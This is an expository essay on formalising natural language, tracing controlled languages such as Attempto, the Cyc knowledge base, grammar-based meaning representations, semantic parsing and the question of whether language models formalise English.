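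*Attempto Controlled English for Knowledge Representation* (Fuchs, Kaljurand and Kuhn, 2008) divides the language's grammar into construction rules and interpretation rules. The construction rules determine which sentences are well formed. A simple sentence has a subject, a present-tense verb, any objects the verb needs, and optional adverbs and prepositional phrases. Writers build longer sentences from simple ones with "and", "or", "if … then", "it is false that" and relative clauses. They can use any English noun, verb, adjective or adverb, but must hyphenate phrasal and prepositional verbs, so "John looks-up an entry" has a different verb from "John looks up the hill".

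Many well-formed sentences in a controlled language would still be ambiguous if read as ordinary English. The interpretation rules assign each one a single meaning based only on its structure. A writer who wants a different meaning has to rephrase the sentence.

| Sentence | Its only meaning in Attempto | How to express the other meaning |
|---|---|---|
| A man sees a girl with a telescope. | The man uses the telescope to see her. | A man sees a girl who has a telescope. |
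| Two girls lift a table. | They lift it together. | Each of two girls lifts a table. |
| A cat is an animal. | At least one cat is an animal. | Every cat is an animal. |
| A customer inserts a card that is valid and has a code. | The customer has a code. | A customer inserts a card that is valid and that has a code. |

The test sentence has to become "Every student reads a book", because Attempto has no past tense. According to Attempto's *ACE 6.7 Interpretation Rules*, the scope of a quantifier such as "every" or "a" begins where the word stands and runs to the end of the sentence. "Every" comes earlier, so "a book" falls within its scope. The rules also make a sentence with "every" equivalent to a conditional, in this case "If there is a student then the student reads a book". The parser turns this into one of Kamp's discourse representation structures:

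[x : student(x)] ⇒ [y : book(y), x reads y]

From there the step to first-order logic is mechanical, and it gives the any-book formula:

∀x (Student(x) → ∃y (Book(y) ∧ Read(x, y)))

For the same-book reading, the writer has to put the book first: "There is a book that every student reads." The phrase "there is a" opens a scope that covers the whole sentence, so the marker for the book now stands outside the conditional:

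[y : book(y), [x : student(x)] ⇒ [ : x reads y]]

∃y (Book(y) ∧ ∀x (Student(x) → Read(x, y)))

Attempto translates "There is a book such that every student reads it" and "There is a book that is read by every student" into the same formula. Each sentence has only one formula, and word order determines the quantifier scope that Montague's grammar handles with its quantifying-in rule.

The position of the marker also determines which pronouns are possible. A writer cannot follow "Every student reads a book" with "It is long", because the marker for the book is inside the conditional and "it" has no particular book to refer to. A pronoun inside the same conditional can refer to the marker, so Attempto correctly handles "If a customer has a card then he enters it", which has the same pattern as the sentence about the farmer and his donkey.

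### What the rules leave to the writer

Attempto's lexicon of nearly 100,000 entries contains word classes and inflected forms but no definitions. As in Montague's fragments, "student" is just a symbol. Attempto's practical advantage over Montague's approach is that a writer can supply the missing knowledge in Attempto itself. Fuchs and colleagues give the example "Every narcissist likes himself." In the same way, a writer can state "Every student is a person", where Montague's theory would have needed a postulate.

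Someone still has to think of the sentence and write it down, including any context it depends on. A teacher who wants to make a claim about her own class has to write something like "Every student who attends the course reads a book". The judgement that made the hidden slot for context hard to fill is still needed, but now the person who knows the answer makes it.

A writer who forgets a rule may get a meaning that no English speaker would consider. In "A man sees a girl with a green dress", Attempto connects the dress to the seeing, as it does with the telescope, so the sentence means that the man uses the dress to see the girl. The formula follows from the rules but doesn't express what the writer meant. Attempto therefore meets the requirements of explicit rules and mechanical interpretation, but it is faithful only when the writer knows the rules well enough to write a sentence whose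 official meaning is the intended one.

### Four scales

Languages as different as Attempto and Simplified Technical English are hard to compare without a common measure. Kuhn rates each language from 1 to 5 on four scales, with English at one end and propositional logic, which only connects whole statements with words like "and" and "not", at the other:

- **Precision** is the degree to which a text's meaning can be read off its form. At 1, most sentences need context. At 5, each text has exactly one meaning, and the rules fix everything that follows from it.
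- **Expressiveness** is the range of things one can state. A language at 3 has quantifiers, relations between things, general rules and negation, like first-order logic. At 5, one can state anything that people can communicate to each other.
- **Naturalness** is closeness to ordinary language. At 3, readers grasp most of the meaning although the sentences are not quite proper English. At 4 the sentences are natural but long texts are clumsy, and at 5 whole texts read naturally.
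- **Simplicity** depends on the length of an exact and complete description of the language. At 5 the description fits on one page, at 4 on ten, and at 3 it needs more than ten. At 1 and 2 nobody can write one.

| Language | Precision | Expressiveness | Naturalness | Simplicity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| English | 1 | 5 | 5 | 1 |
| Simplified Technical English | 2 | 5 | 5 | 1 |
| Attempto Controlled English | 4 | 3 | 4 | 3 |
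| Naproche | 5 | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| First-order logic | 5 | 3 | 1 | 4 |

Simplified Technical English scores 1 for simplicity because its rules restrict English without defining it, so they rely on everything a reader already knows about the language. Attempto scores below 5 for precision because its definition doesn't settle some inferences, such as those from plurals and from verbs like "can" and "must", so people who use it for reasoning have to add axioms for them. Naproche closes such gaps but is somewhat less natural.

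Across the 100 languages, precision and simplicity rise together, with a rank correlation of 0.90, where 1 means complete agreement. More precise languages tend to be less expressive (−0.66) and less natural (−0.67). No language scores 5 on all four scales, and Kuhn thinks none could. The correlations describe only the languages that designers happened to build, and Kuhn assigned the ratings himself, sometimes by a best guess. But the pattern is not an accident, because a designer who wants complete rules of interpretation has to leave out whatever nobody knows how to interpret by rule.

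A less expressive language can be easier to define and to check for contradictions. The smallest language in the survey consists of four patterns from Aristotle's logic, such as "Every A is a B" and "Some A is not a B". Its full definition takes a few lines, but it cannot express the test sentence because it has no verbs like "read". E2V, which Ian Pratt-Hartmann introduced in 2001, allows sentences as complicated as "Every artist who employs a carpenter despises every beekeeper who admires him". All its sentences translate into formulas that need only two variables, as both formulas for the test sentence do. A computer can always determine whether a text translated into such formulas contradicts itself, although this may take impractically long. Logicians have proved that no procedure can do this for first-order logic as a whole.

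### How well people read controlled languages

Kuhn also reviewed the studies of whether controlled languages help people. Two studies, from 1995 and 1996, found that people understood texts significantly better when they were written in the predecessor of Simplified Technical English. The effect was particularly large for complex texts and non-native speakers. A 1998 study found a difference in the same direction, but it was not statistically significant.

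The gains in translation have been larger. One company's controlled language reportedly cut translation time to a fifth in 1982, and another made correcting machine translations three or four times faster in 1990. A more recent language saved only 20% of the correction time. The large gains came when translation programs were much worse, so they are a poor guide to what a company would save now.

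For the languages with a formal interpretation, researchers mostly tested whether people found them easier than the usual technical notation. In one of Kuhn's own experiments, people understood Attempto more easily and quickly than a common notation for ontologies, which are formal descriptions of the concepts in a subject. Ordinary users could also correctly interpret statements in CLEF, a language for database queries, but tests of another language, Rabbit, had mixed results. Several of these researchers had designed the languages they tested, and being easier than a technical notation is not a very high standard. Readers can also feel sure of what a sentence means and be wrong. For example, most English speakers would probably take "a card that is valid and has a code" to mean that the card has the code.

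### Why writing is harder

Readers of a controlled language don't need to know its restrictions, because a correct text contains only permitted sentences. Writers do, and they can easily break them by accident because a forbidden sentence still looks like normal English. Caterpillar gave up its controlled language in 1982, partly because it could not enforce guidelines as vague as "Avoid long and complicated sentences" in the manuals its writers produced. In 1991 the company began work on a successor with restrictions it could enforce and the more modest aim of making translation cheaper.

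The simplest aid for writers is a program that checks the finished text. Ford has used one since the 1990s for assembly instructions such as "APPLY GREASE TO RUBBER O-RING AND CORE OPENING". Attempto's parser shows where a sentence breaks the rules and suggests a correction. If a sentence breaks no rule, the parser paraphrases it in simpler Attempto sentences. For the sentence about the card that "is valid and has a code", it returns three short sentences, one of which says that the customer has the code. A writer who meant that the card has the code can then change the wording to "that is valid and that has a code". The paraphrase can reveal errors that a grammar check cannot, provided the writer reads it.

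Predictive editors prevent forbidden sentences by offering the writer, at each point, only the words that the grammar allows next. This requires a formal grammar, which Simplified Technical English does not have. Even with such an editor, writers may struggle to find a permitted way of saying something.

Users of Drafter-II, a system from the late 1990s for writing instructions to word processors and diary programs, built each sentence from a stub like "Schedule this event by applying this method". They filled each gap by choosing from a list instead of typing, so that "this event" might become "the appointment". The program recorded these choices, so the intended meaning was clear to it even if the finished sentence was ambiguous. This put to practical use Montague's idea of assigning meanings to derivations instead of strings. However, the language was among the least expressive in Kuhn's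 survey and could not express general statements about "every" thing of some kind.

### Language models as the writers

A language model can now do the writing, which leaves people the easier task of reading. *ABDA-NL* (2026) describes a program of this kind for exploring which arguments about a case hold up against the others. A user describes a new fact or rule in plain English, and a language model proposes a formal version. The user sees the exact formal statement before it takes effect. The program accepts only well-formed statements that use symbols already in the system. A separate reasoning engine, which contains no language model, calculates the consequences. Fixed templates turn the rules into English sentences, so the wording on the screen always corresponds to the formula. If the formal version doesn't match what the user meant, the error is visible, but the user still has to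 notice it.

*Visored* (Zhai, Chen et al., 2026) does something similar for mathematics. Proof checkers such as Lean accept only proofs written in a code-like notation. A translation into that notation can pass the check and still state something different from the original, and mathematicians who do not know the notation cannot spot the difference. In Visored, the language model instead writes its proof in a controlled mathematical English. To show that (1/2 + 1/3)(1/2 − 1/3) is 5/36, it writes that the product equals (1/2)² − (1/3)², that this equals 1/4 − 1/9, and that this equals 5/36. Each line opens with "We have" or "Then". The parser matches the sentences against a list of templates, and a solver has to justify each step. An expression like 1/x is acceptable only if the solver can show that x is not zero. When a check fails, the program shows where, and the language model rewrites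 that part.

An agent running on the language model Claude produced proofs that Visored accepted for 222 of 244 competition problems. Zhai and colleagues added missing rules to the solver while working through these problems, so the result shows what the language can express, not how well the system would do on new problems. The agent also received each problem already stated in controlled English, so it did not have to translate the problems, a step where errors can occur. It solved seven of 20 problems from the International Mathematical Olympiad, and the researchers attribute the failures to gaps in their solver, such as missing trigonometric identities. They expect mathematicians to find these proofs easier to inspect than Lean code, which is plausible, but they have not tested it.

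One objection to giving a language model this role is that, like human writers, it would have difficulty writing within the rules. *Stress-Testing the Reasoning Competence of LLMs With Proofs Under Minimal Formalism* (2026) considers having language models reason in a controlled English and points out that one would first have to define the language formally and give them the whole specification. Visored suggests that this difficulty is manageable. Its agent worked from a written description of the language, without any special training, and corrected itself from the error messages. A language model can also keep rewriting a sentence until the checker accepts it, whereas human writers of controlled languages often tired of doing so.

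Controlled English can also serve as input to a language model. *When Prompt Engineering Meets Software Engineering* (2025) introduces CNL-P, a controlled language for writing prompts, with a grammar, a tool that converts ordinary English into CNL-P and another that checks the result. CNL-P makes the instructions more uniform, but a language model still interprets them by calculating probabilities, so a correct CNL-P prompt, unlike an Attempto text, has no guaranteed interpretation.

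How much a controlled language restricts affects security when the text states what an AI agent may do on someone's behalf. *Authenticated Delegation and Authorized AI Agents* (2025) suggests writing these permissions in a controlled language as a compromise between free English and a rigid format. If the language allows too much, the permissions become ambiguous and the agent is more exposed to prompt injection, in which an attacker plants instructions in text that the agent reads. If it allows too little, it is as inflexible for users as the rigid format.

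All of these systems need someone present to write or approve the text. Laws, medical records and newspaper articles already exist in ordinary English, and most of their authors are not available to say whether they meant one book or several.

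## What happened when researchers tried to formalise unrestricted text?

A program that has to interpret existing text cannot ask the author to rephrase it, and much of the information it needs is not in the text. In "The police arrested the demonstrators because they feared violence", "they" refers to the police, but in "The police arrested the demonstrators because they advocated violence", it refers to the demonstrators. The sentences have the same structure, so a fixed pronoun rule like Attempto's would get one of them wrong. People get both right because they know something about police and demonstrators.

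In *CYC*, the American computer scientist Douglas Lenat (1995) used this pair to explain why he had set out in 1984 to write such knowledge down. He saw little hope in programs that learn by reading, because reading already requires the knowledge they are supposed to gain from it. He planned instead to have people write about a million statements by hand to "prime the pump". He expected that from the mid-1990s the program, called Cyc, would understand enough to learn the rest from text. No encyclopaedia contains these statements, because everyone knows them. For example, you have to be awake to eat, and half a lump of peanut butter is still a lump of peanut butter, whereas half a table is not a table.

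### Cyc's logic

Lenat's team first stored knowledge as a record for each thing, with labelled slots for its properties. The format was awkward for "Every married person married someone", which needs quantifiers, and for statements about what one person believes another wants. By the late 1980s the team had moved to CycL, a language that contains all of first-order logic and also allows statements about other statements. In CycL the any-book reading of the test sentence is roughly

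(forAll ?x (implies (isa ?x Student) (thereExists ?y (and (isa ?y Book) (reads ?x ?y)))))

Montague could already formalise both readings of an ambiguous sentence. Cyc's builders wanted to add the knowledge a program needs to choose between them. *Getting from Generative AI to Trustworthy AI* (Lenat and Marcus, 2023), which describes Cyc, compares "Every Swede has a king" with "Every Swede has a mother". The sentences have the same grammar, yet anyone who knows about monarchies and families understands that Swedes share a king but not a mother.

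Cyc's rules can be used, for example, to infer whether a person who sees their daughter take her first step is smiling. The rules include that a daughter is one's child, that people love their children, that a first step is an achievement, that the achievement of someone you love makes you happy, and that happy people smile. The program assumes that the person is not smiling and combines the rules, two at a time, until it derives a contradiction. It then rejects the assumption and concludes that the person is smiling, and the steps also serve as an explanation. The logic is sound, but the conclusion is only very likely, because people do not always smile when they are happy.

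Almost every statement in Cyc is true only by default and within a context, such as the year 2023 or the fictional world of Star Wars. When arguments conflict, the program usually follows the more specific one. For example, if most Spaniards speak mainly Spanish at home but most residents of Vitoria speak mainly Basque, it infers that Fred, a Spaniard from Vitoria, speaks mainly Basque.

### Why Cyc stayed hard to extend

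To find out what was missing, the staff read random texts and looked for places where the writer had relied on the reader's common sense. In "The horse was led into the barn while its head was still wet", "its" refers to the horse. If "head" is changed to "roof", "its" refers to the barn. A staff member would then record that horses have heads and barns have roofs, generalise the first statement to animals, and add that a thing with a head normally has only one. Good generalisations saved a great deal of work. One rule about the biological classification of species replaced roughly a hundred million statements like "no moose is a mouse".

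Building Cyc took 2,000 person-years over four decades, according to Lenat and Marcus, and produced tens of millions of statements. Someone had to check that each was true by default, general enough and in the right context. Larger teams produced less in total because their members lost track of each other's work. Yuxi Liu's *Cyc*, a highly critical 2025 history of the project, puts the total at 30 million rules and 200 million dollars, or about seven dollars a rule.

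The expressive language also made reasoning slow. A general theorem prover could in principle work on any set of CycL statements, but it timed out on more than a million consecutive queries, and the team quietly switched it off around 2013. Cyc relied instead on over 1,100 specialised reasoning programs, one of which only balances chemical equations. A new application often needed a new program, which the team designed by asking human experts how they avoided the long chain of steps. Lenat had already accepted in 1995 that the system would miss some conclusions that follow from its statements.

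Outsiders could rarely test whether all this knowledge was useful, because Cyc was proprietary. In one early trial, the company Vulcan gave three teams four months to encode 70 pages of a chemistry textbook and then tested their programs on new exam questions. All three did about as well as a typical student. The team from Cycorp, Lenat's company, used a knowledge base about a hundred times larger than its rivals', but could not show that the extra knowledge helped. Each team's work cost on the order of 10,000 dollars a page.

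Cyc never learned for itself in the way Lenat had hoped. MIT Technology Review's *An AI with 30 Years' Worth of Knowledge Finally Goes to Work* (2016) reported that its makers considered it ready for use after 31 years, but most of its knowledge still came from people. Liu concludes that Cyc shows no evidence of general intelligence and partly blames Cycorp's secrecy. *Building Trustworthy AI by Addressing its 16+2 Desiderata with Goal-Directed Commonsense Reasoning* (2025) likewise suggests that researchers may have neglected Cyc because it was closed. Cycorp withdrew OpenCyc, a free subset, in 2017 and has concentrated on commercial customers. Stephen Wolfram, who took a different route with his own computational language, never managed to use Cyc, but in *Remembering Doug Lenat (1950–2023) and His Quest to Capture the World* (2023) he called it "a magnificent experiment".

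### What Lenat and Marcus thought Cyc could still offer

Lenat and Marcus conceded that Cyc's command of English was not good enough and that chatbots were far better at conversation. They proposed combining the two. Cyc could check a language model's output for falsehoods and derive millions or billions of commonsense statements as training text. It could also draw further conclusions from a conversation and give explanations that list the source of every step.

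In the other direction, a language model could translate English into CycL. Lenat and Marcus asked GPT-3, an early OpenAI language model, to translate a question about whether the listener had touched something blue in Paris on a certain day in 2022. The result looked plausible, but in the formula the date touched the object. Lenat and Marcus thought it might still be easier for Cyc to repair such a formula than to translate the sentence from scratch.

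The proposal to use Cyc as a source of common sense is less convincing now, because its examples of chatbots' mistakes come from 2023 and language models have improved enormously since. The case for using it to generate explanations is stronger. In a project with the Cleveland Clinic, researchers had a large number of statistical links between patients' mutations and their diseases, many of them spurious. Cyc searched for a chain of causes that could explain a link, such as one from a mutation through a protein to bone loss. Such a chain often implied further predictions, which the researchers could check against the patients' records.

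### A grammar for almost all of edited English

In 1993, while Cyc's staff were recording facts about the world, linguists began the English Resource Grammar, an open-source grammar of English. They wrote its rules by hand in a framework called Head-Driven Phrase Structure Grammar, in which each word carries detailed information, including what other phrases it requires and what it contributes to the meaning of the sentence.

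The grammar parses 94% of reasonably well-edited English, according to the 2025 release documentation quoted in *Comparing LLM-generated and human-authored news text using formal syntactic theory* (2025). It is also designed to reject strings that are impossible in English. This is far beyond anything Montague attempted. But parsing a sentence only means finding an analysis, not necessarily the one the writer meant. A long sentence may have a great many analyses, and a program trained on examples that people have annotated usually has to rank them.

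For meaning the grammar uses Minimal Recursion Semantics, which postpones decisions about scope. Instead of a finished formula, it produces separate pieces, some with a gap. For the test sentence, with some details left out, they are:

- A: for every x such that Student(x), [gap]
- B: for some y such that Book(y), [gap]
- C: Read(x, y)

To get a formula, one fits the pieces together so that each appears once and every variable lies within the scope of its quantifier. Putting B into the gap in A, and C into the gap in B, gives the any-book formula, while putting A into the gap in B, and C into the gap in A, gives the same-book formula. No other arrangement is possible, so the pieces represent exactly the two readings. Linguists call such a representation underspecified. It is practical because a simple sentence with five quantifiers can have up to 120 orders of scope, and many uses don't require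 a choice between them. The grammar is no use to a program that does need to choose, because it lacks the knowledge about kings and mothers that Cyc's staff were writing down. In the grammar, "student" remains a bare symbol, as it was for Montague.

Researchers have drawn some of this knowledge from other sources. *A Logic-based Approach for Recognizing Textual Entailment Supported by Ontological Background Knowledge* (2013) turned the grammar's analyses into first-order formulas and added background facts to test whether one text entails another. Researchers are still developing and using the grammar. The 2025 study used it to compare news text written by language models and by people, and *From Parallels to Divergence* (2026) used Minimal Recursion Semantics as a common notation for the output of several grammars.

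### Boxer and the Parallel Meaning Bank

Johan Bos's program Boxer commits itself to a complete logical form. It produces the discourse representation structures that Kamp devised for sentences like the one about the farmer and the donkey. Its input is a sentence that another program has already analysed with combinatory categorial grammar, in which every word has a category specifying what it combines with and on which side. As *The Parallel Meaning Bank* (2017) explains, Boxer assigns each word a small structure and combines these with the lambda calculus, much as in Montague's derivations. If "every" takes scope over "a", the test sentence becomes roughly

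[x : student(x)] ⇒ [e, y : book(y), read(e), Agent(e, x), Theme(e, y)]

Here e is a reading event, Agent links it to the reader, and Theme links it to the thing read. The format resembles Attempto's, but the writer does not need to know any rules.

The drawback is that a program now makes the choices. The Parallel Meaning Bank, a collection of texts in several languages paired with discourse representation structures, therefore sorts its data by how much of it people have checked. According to *Scope-enhanced Compositional Semantic Parsing for DRT* (2024), annotators have verified the gold part by hand and corrected some of the silver part, while the bronze part is the unchecked output of the program Boxer. The gold part is where one can be fairly confident that a formula matches its sentence, because a person has checked every one.

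Researchers have used the collection to train and compare parsers. *The First Shared Task on Discourse Representation Structure Parsing* (2020) describes a competition whose organisers flattened the nested structures into lists of clauses for scoring. The 2024 parser still gave scope special treatment. It used a newer notation by Bos that replaces the boxes with graphs and expresses "every" through negation. In this notation, "Every student read a book" becomes "There is no student who did not read a book".

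### Abstract Meaning Representation

Annotators can work through ordinary text much faster if they don't have to settle its logic. Abstract Meaning Representation, or AMR, which computational linguists introduced in 2013, asks them to record who did what to whom as a single graph per sentence. For the test sentence, the standard notation is:

```
(r / read-01
   :ARG0 (s / student
            :mod (e / every))
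   :ARG1 (b / book))
```

The letters r, s, e and b name the nodes of the graph, and the word after each slash is the concept. "Read-01" is one numbered sense of the verb in a dictionary called PropBank. ARG0 is the reader and ARG1 is the thing read. AMR omits articles and tense, so "Every student reads the book" has the same graph.

The AMR graph no longer distinguishes the two readings of the test sentence, and unlike the pieces of Minimal Recursion Semantics, it does not determine which readings are possible. The word "every" appears as a modifier of "student", as "young" would, and nothing marks its scope. In the usual translation of an AMR graph into logic, each node becomes an object that exists, so the formula means roughly that some student with the property "every" read a book. One can no longer derive "Ann read a book" by rule from "Every student read a book" and "Ann is a student".

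AMR's designers accepted this to make annotation quick and consistent, and such a graph is good enough for finding out which companies bought which others in a collection of news reports. Other researchers have tried to restore what it leaves out. James Pustejovsky, Ken Lai and Nianwen Xue proposed a way to add quantifier scope in 2019, and *Intensionalizing Abstract Meaning Representations* (2021) covered both scope and contexts, such as beliefs, that do not imply the truth of what they contain. Each addition gives the annotator another decision to make. *Widely Interpretable Semantic Representation* (2023) instead dropped the numbered verb senses to make the scheme easier to apply.

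### Learning to translate questions into logic

Before language models, researchers also tried to have programs learn the translation into logical forms, which they call semantic parsing. Zettlemoyer and Collins (2005), in *Learning to Map Sentences to Logical Form*, worked with 880 questions to a database of United States geography. People had paired each question with a formula. "What states border Texas", for example, has the formula

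λx (State(x) ∧ Borders(x, Texas)),

which denotes the set of states that border Texas. A computer can evaluate the formula against the database and return the answer.

Nobody told the program which word corresponded to which part of the formula. It started with a small dictionary that included the names of the states, and for each training question it listed every pairing of a string of words with a category that the formula might require. For "Utah borders Idaho", this gives the correct entry

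borders := (S\NP)/NP : λx λy Borders(y, x)

along with nonsense, such as an entry in which "borders" means Idaho. The part before the colon specifies that "borders" needs a noun phrase to its right and then another to its left to form a sentence. The program then looked for the most probable derivation that led to the right formula and kept only the entries used in it. This cut the average number of entries per geography question from about 394 to about five.

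The probability of a formula L and a derivation T, given a sentence S, is

P(L, T | S) = exp(f(L, T, S) · θ) / Σ exp(f(L′, T′, S) · θ)

where f counts how often the derivation uses each dictionary entry, θ contains a learned weight for each entry, and the sum runs over all the formulas L′ and derivations T′ that the grammar allows for the sentence. The program can therefore choose between two meanings of "New York", the city and the state, although only on the basis of how useful each entry was in training.

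| Database | Training questions | Test questions | Correct among those parsed | Correct among all |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Geography | 600 | 280 | 96.25% | 79.29% |
| Job listings | 500 | 140 | 97.36% | 79.29% |

The program produced a fully correct formula for 222 of the 280 geography questions and usually produced no formula for the rest. This suits a database interface, because users are better off with no answer than with a wrong one. It failed on "Through which states does the Mississippi run", for example, because none of its dictionary entries let "run" connect with a "through" at the front of the sentence. An earlier system produced about as many correct formulas but more wrong ones, even though its developers had given it a much fuller dictionary.

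The formulas have an advantage over Montague's because "borders" is no longer an arbitrary symbol. The database records which states border which. But relying on a database also limits the approach. The geography parser has no symbol for "student" or "read", and people would have to write hundreds of new formulas before it could handle questions about a library.

### The price of coverage

Designers of controlled languages gain precision by limiting what people may write. Projects that accepted ordinary English had to make other compromises. The English Resource Grammar and AMR cover most text because they leave difficult questions of meaning unresolved, and AMR's graphs do not show which questions those are. Boxer resolves them, but someone has to check the result. Zettlemoyer and Collins limited themselves to one database, which let them produce formulas that a computer could evaluate.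 Cyc was not limited to one subject and represented meaning in the most depth, but its builders never found a reliable way to translate English into CycL automatically.

These shortcomings have a common cause. The rules of grammar allow far more interpretations than a speaker has in mind, so something other than the rules has to choose among them. Cyc's staff tried to write down the knowledge needed to choose, but this took too long. Statistical programs learned from examples how to choose, but people first had to annotate the examples with formulas or grammatical analyses, and few people can do that well. Language models avoid this bottleneck because they train mostly on unannotated text, but their training does not require them to produce formulas.

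## In what sense might a language model be a formalisation?

People who describe a language model as a formalisation of natural language may mean any of three things:

- A language model is an exactly defined mathematical object.
- Training has given it an implicit formalism, a system of structured meaning that shapes its output although nobody has written the system down.
- It makes explicit formalisation practicable, because it can write formulas and other exact notation far faster than the logicians and annotators of earlier projects.

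The claim that a language model contains an implicit formalism neither implies nor follows from the claim that it can formalise sentences explicitly. A model might translate every sentence into the right formula without containing anything like Montague's rules. It might also contain such rules but be bad at writing formulas, as most English speakers are.

### An exact function over text

A language model is an exactly defined mathematical object. Anyone with a copy and enough computing power can work out the probability it gives any next token. Wolfram's *What Is ChatGPT Doing … and Why Does It Work?* (2023) explains why these probabilities have to come from a function rather than a table of counts. The roughly 40,000 common English words make 1.6 billion possible pairs and some 60 trillion possible triples, but the web and digitised books hold only several hundred billion words. Most longer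 sequences never occur in that text, so the function has to estimate their probabilities from similar text.

A formalisation of English, however, needs rules for which expressions are well formed and what they mean, and the probabilities don't provide these rules. In *How linguistics learned to stop worrying and love the language models*, Futrell and Mahowald (2026) give an example in which GPT-2, an early OpenAI language model, assigns the ungrammatical "Snails died the old" a probability of about 2⁻⁴⁹. The grammatical "The ancient crustaceans expired" gets about 2⁻⁵⁵, which is 64 times lower, because its words are rarer. Sentence length and plausibility also affect the probability, so one cannot pick a value and count everything above it as English.

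Truth conditions are missing too. In a given context, "Every student read a book" has one probability, whichever of its two readings the writer intends. That probability is also the same whether or not Ann and Ben did their reading, unless the preceding text mentions it. The function formalises the distribution of text, meaning how likely each continuation is. The further training that makes a chatbot more helpful changes this distribution, but the output is still a probability for each token. *Large Language Models are not Models of Natural Language* (2021) sums up this view in its subtitle, "they are Corpus Models", where a corpus is a body of text.

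### Why probable steps do not add up to a proof

Entailment is transitive. If A entails B and B entails C, then A entails C, because every logical model in which A is true is one in which B is true, and therefore one in which C is true. Long proofs depend on this property. High probability resembles a looser form of entailment, in that "It is a bird" makes "It flies" probable, but it is not transitive, so a logic built from such links could not support long proofs in the same way.

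Suppose that a zoo has 100 birds, of which 95 fly and five are penguins. For a bird picked at random,

P(bird | penguin) = 1

P(flies | bird) = 0.95

P(flies | penguin) = 0.

A penguin is certainly a bird, and a bird very probably flies, yet no penguin flies. Inferences like these are sure to chain together only if each probability is exactly 1. At 0.95 there are exceptions, which may be the cases one started with.

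New information also cannot undo an entailment, because if A entails B, then A together with any further statement still entails B. But learning that the bird is a penguin cuts the probability that it flies from 0.95 to 0. Exceptions like this are why nearly all of Cyc's statements held only by default.

The probabilities in a language model are a step further from entailment, because they concern words rather than birds. "Fly" is a very likely continuation of "Penguins cannot", even though penguins don't fly. A language model may still reason correctly about penguins. Current models give "no" a high probability after the question "Can penguins fly?", and to do so they must calculate something more than the association between "bird" and "fly". The zoo example shows only that the probabilities are not themselves a logic. Whether a model contains an implicit formalism depends on whether the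 calculation behind those probabilities follows rules of meaning.

### The company a word keeps

The idea that we can learn about meaning by studying where words occur is much older than language models. In 1954 the American linguist Zellig Harris argued that words that differ in meaning also differ in distribution. "Oculist" and "eye-doctor" fit into almost all the same sentences, but "lawyer" is out of place in many sentences about eye examinations. The British linguist J. R. Firth wrote in 1957, "You shall know a word by the company it keeps." Researchers now call this approach distributional semantics.

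The simplest way to represent a word like "student" as a vector is to count how often each word in a list of context words occurs near it. "Pupil" gets a similar vector, and "volcano" gets a very different one. Montague's theory had only numbered symbols for these words, which don't show that "student" and "pupil" are related. But the vectors record similarity of use, which is not the same as similarity of meaning. "Hot" and "cold" are opposites but occur in much the same contexts. The method helps least with "every" and "a", which occur near almost everything and which Montague explained best.

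### Adjectives as matrices

Word vectors alone do not give the meanings of sentences. Adding them would give "The dog bit the man" and "The man bit the dog" the same meaning. In 2010 Bob Coecke, Mehrnoosh Sadrzadeh and Stephen Clark published a mathematical scheme in which a sentence's grammar determines how its vectors combine. Marco Baroni, Raffaella Bernardi and Roberto Zamparelli developed a similar programme in "Frege in Space" (2014). Both groups kept Montague's idea that some words denote functions, but used functions that can be written as grids of numbers. A noun is a vector. An adjective turns one noun meaning into another, so it is a matrix, a grid with rows and columns.

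Take just two context words, "drink" and "healthy", and suppose that the vectors, in that order, are

tea = (10, 2)

wall = (0, 1).

Let the matrix for "green" have the rows (0.8, 0) and (0.5, 1). To apply it, one multiplies each row by the noun's vector, number by number, and adds up the products:

green tea = (0.8 × 10 + 0 × 2, 0.5 × 10 + 1 × 2) = (8, 7)

green wall = (0.8 × 0 + 0 × 1, 0.5 × 0 + 1 × 1) = (0, 1).

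The 0.5 in the matrix means that the green version of something people drink will occur more often near "healthy". The same matrix therefore changes "tea" a lot and leaves "wall" alone, much as Montague's "big" could affect "flea" and "animal" differently. These numbers are invented, but in real systems a computer collects phrases like "green tea" and "green door" from a corpus, counts the contexts of each whole phrase, and finds the matrix that best turns the nouns' vectors into the phrases' vectors. One can then apply the matrix to a noun that never occurred with "green" in the corpus.

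The same algebra can express truth. Let Ann and *Emma* be (1, 0) and Ben and *Dracula* be (0, 1), and let the matrix for "read" have the rows (1, 0) and (0, 1), so that Ann read only *Emma* and Ben read only *Dracula*. Multiplying Ben's vector by the matrix and then by the vector for *Dracula* gives 1, meaning true. With *Emma* the result is 0. But the vectors now just label individuals, and somebody had to fill in the matrix by looking at who read what, which counts from a corpus do not show.

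The scheme became unmanageable as the vectors grew. If a noun has 300 numbers, an adjective needs 300 × 300, or 90,000. A transitive verb that turns two nouns into a sentence vector of the same length needs 27 million. An adverb like "quickly", which turns one verb phrase into another, needs 8.1 billion. The computer must learn each grid separately from phrases that contain the word, and most words are too rare for that. Edward Grefenstette rebuilt parts of logic in this format in 2013, but he had to add operations of a different kind for the quantifiers "every" and "some".

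Language models scaled because their designers dropped the link between a word's grammatical type and the shape of its function. Every token gets a vector of the same length, and one shared set of weights combines these vectors. Futrell and Mahowald's reply to their critics, *You Can't Fight in Here! This is BBS!* (2026), raises the possibility that training has still led language models to the goal of "Frege in Space", a complete version of Montague's semantics in vectors. They present this as something to investigate, and nobody has yet shown it.

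### Wolfram's semantic grammar

In 2023, Wolfram was more confident that ChatGPT had found a system. The ordinary rules for nouns and verbs permit "Inquisitive electrons eat blue theories for fish", but ChatGPT seldom produced such nonsense. He inferred that it had learned a "semantic grammar", a set of rules for which concepts go together. One rule might be that objects can move, where an object is anything that stays the same thing wherever it is. "The elephant traveled to the Moon" would follow the rules even though it is false, because they determine only what makes sense. Montague's theory has no rules of this kind.

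Wolfram suspected that the rules were fairly simple and that people could write them down. He compared the task to the history of logic. Aristotle described patterns of argument in ordinary language, and two millennia later logicians used such patterns to build the formal systems that underlie digital circuits.

The weak step in this argument is inferring from ChatGPT's success that language has simple rules. ChatGPT's fluency showed that 175 billion weights are enough to capture the regularities of meaningful text, but not that a readable set of rules would be enough. Wolfram himself said there may be nothing more to say than that the weights somehow capture them. When he plotted the path of a growing text through a network's vector space, he found no visible law.

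He also trained a small network on strings of balanced brackets, a language with a well-known rule. After about ten million examples, it completed short strings correctly but failed on longer ones, and in one case it gave a probability of 15% to a closing bracket with no partner. The network had only 400,000 weights, so its performance doesn't indicate what current language models can do. It does show that a network can behave much as if it followed a rule, up to a point, without following it.

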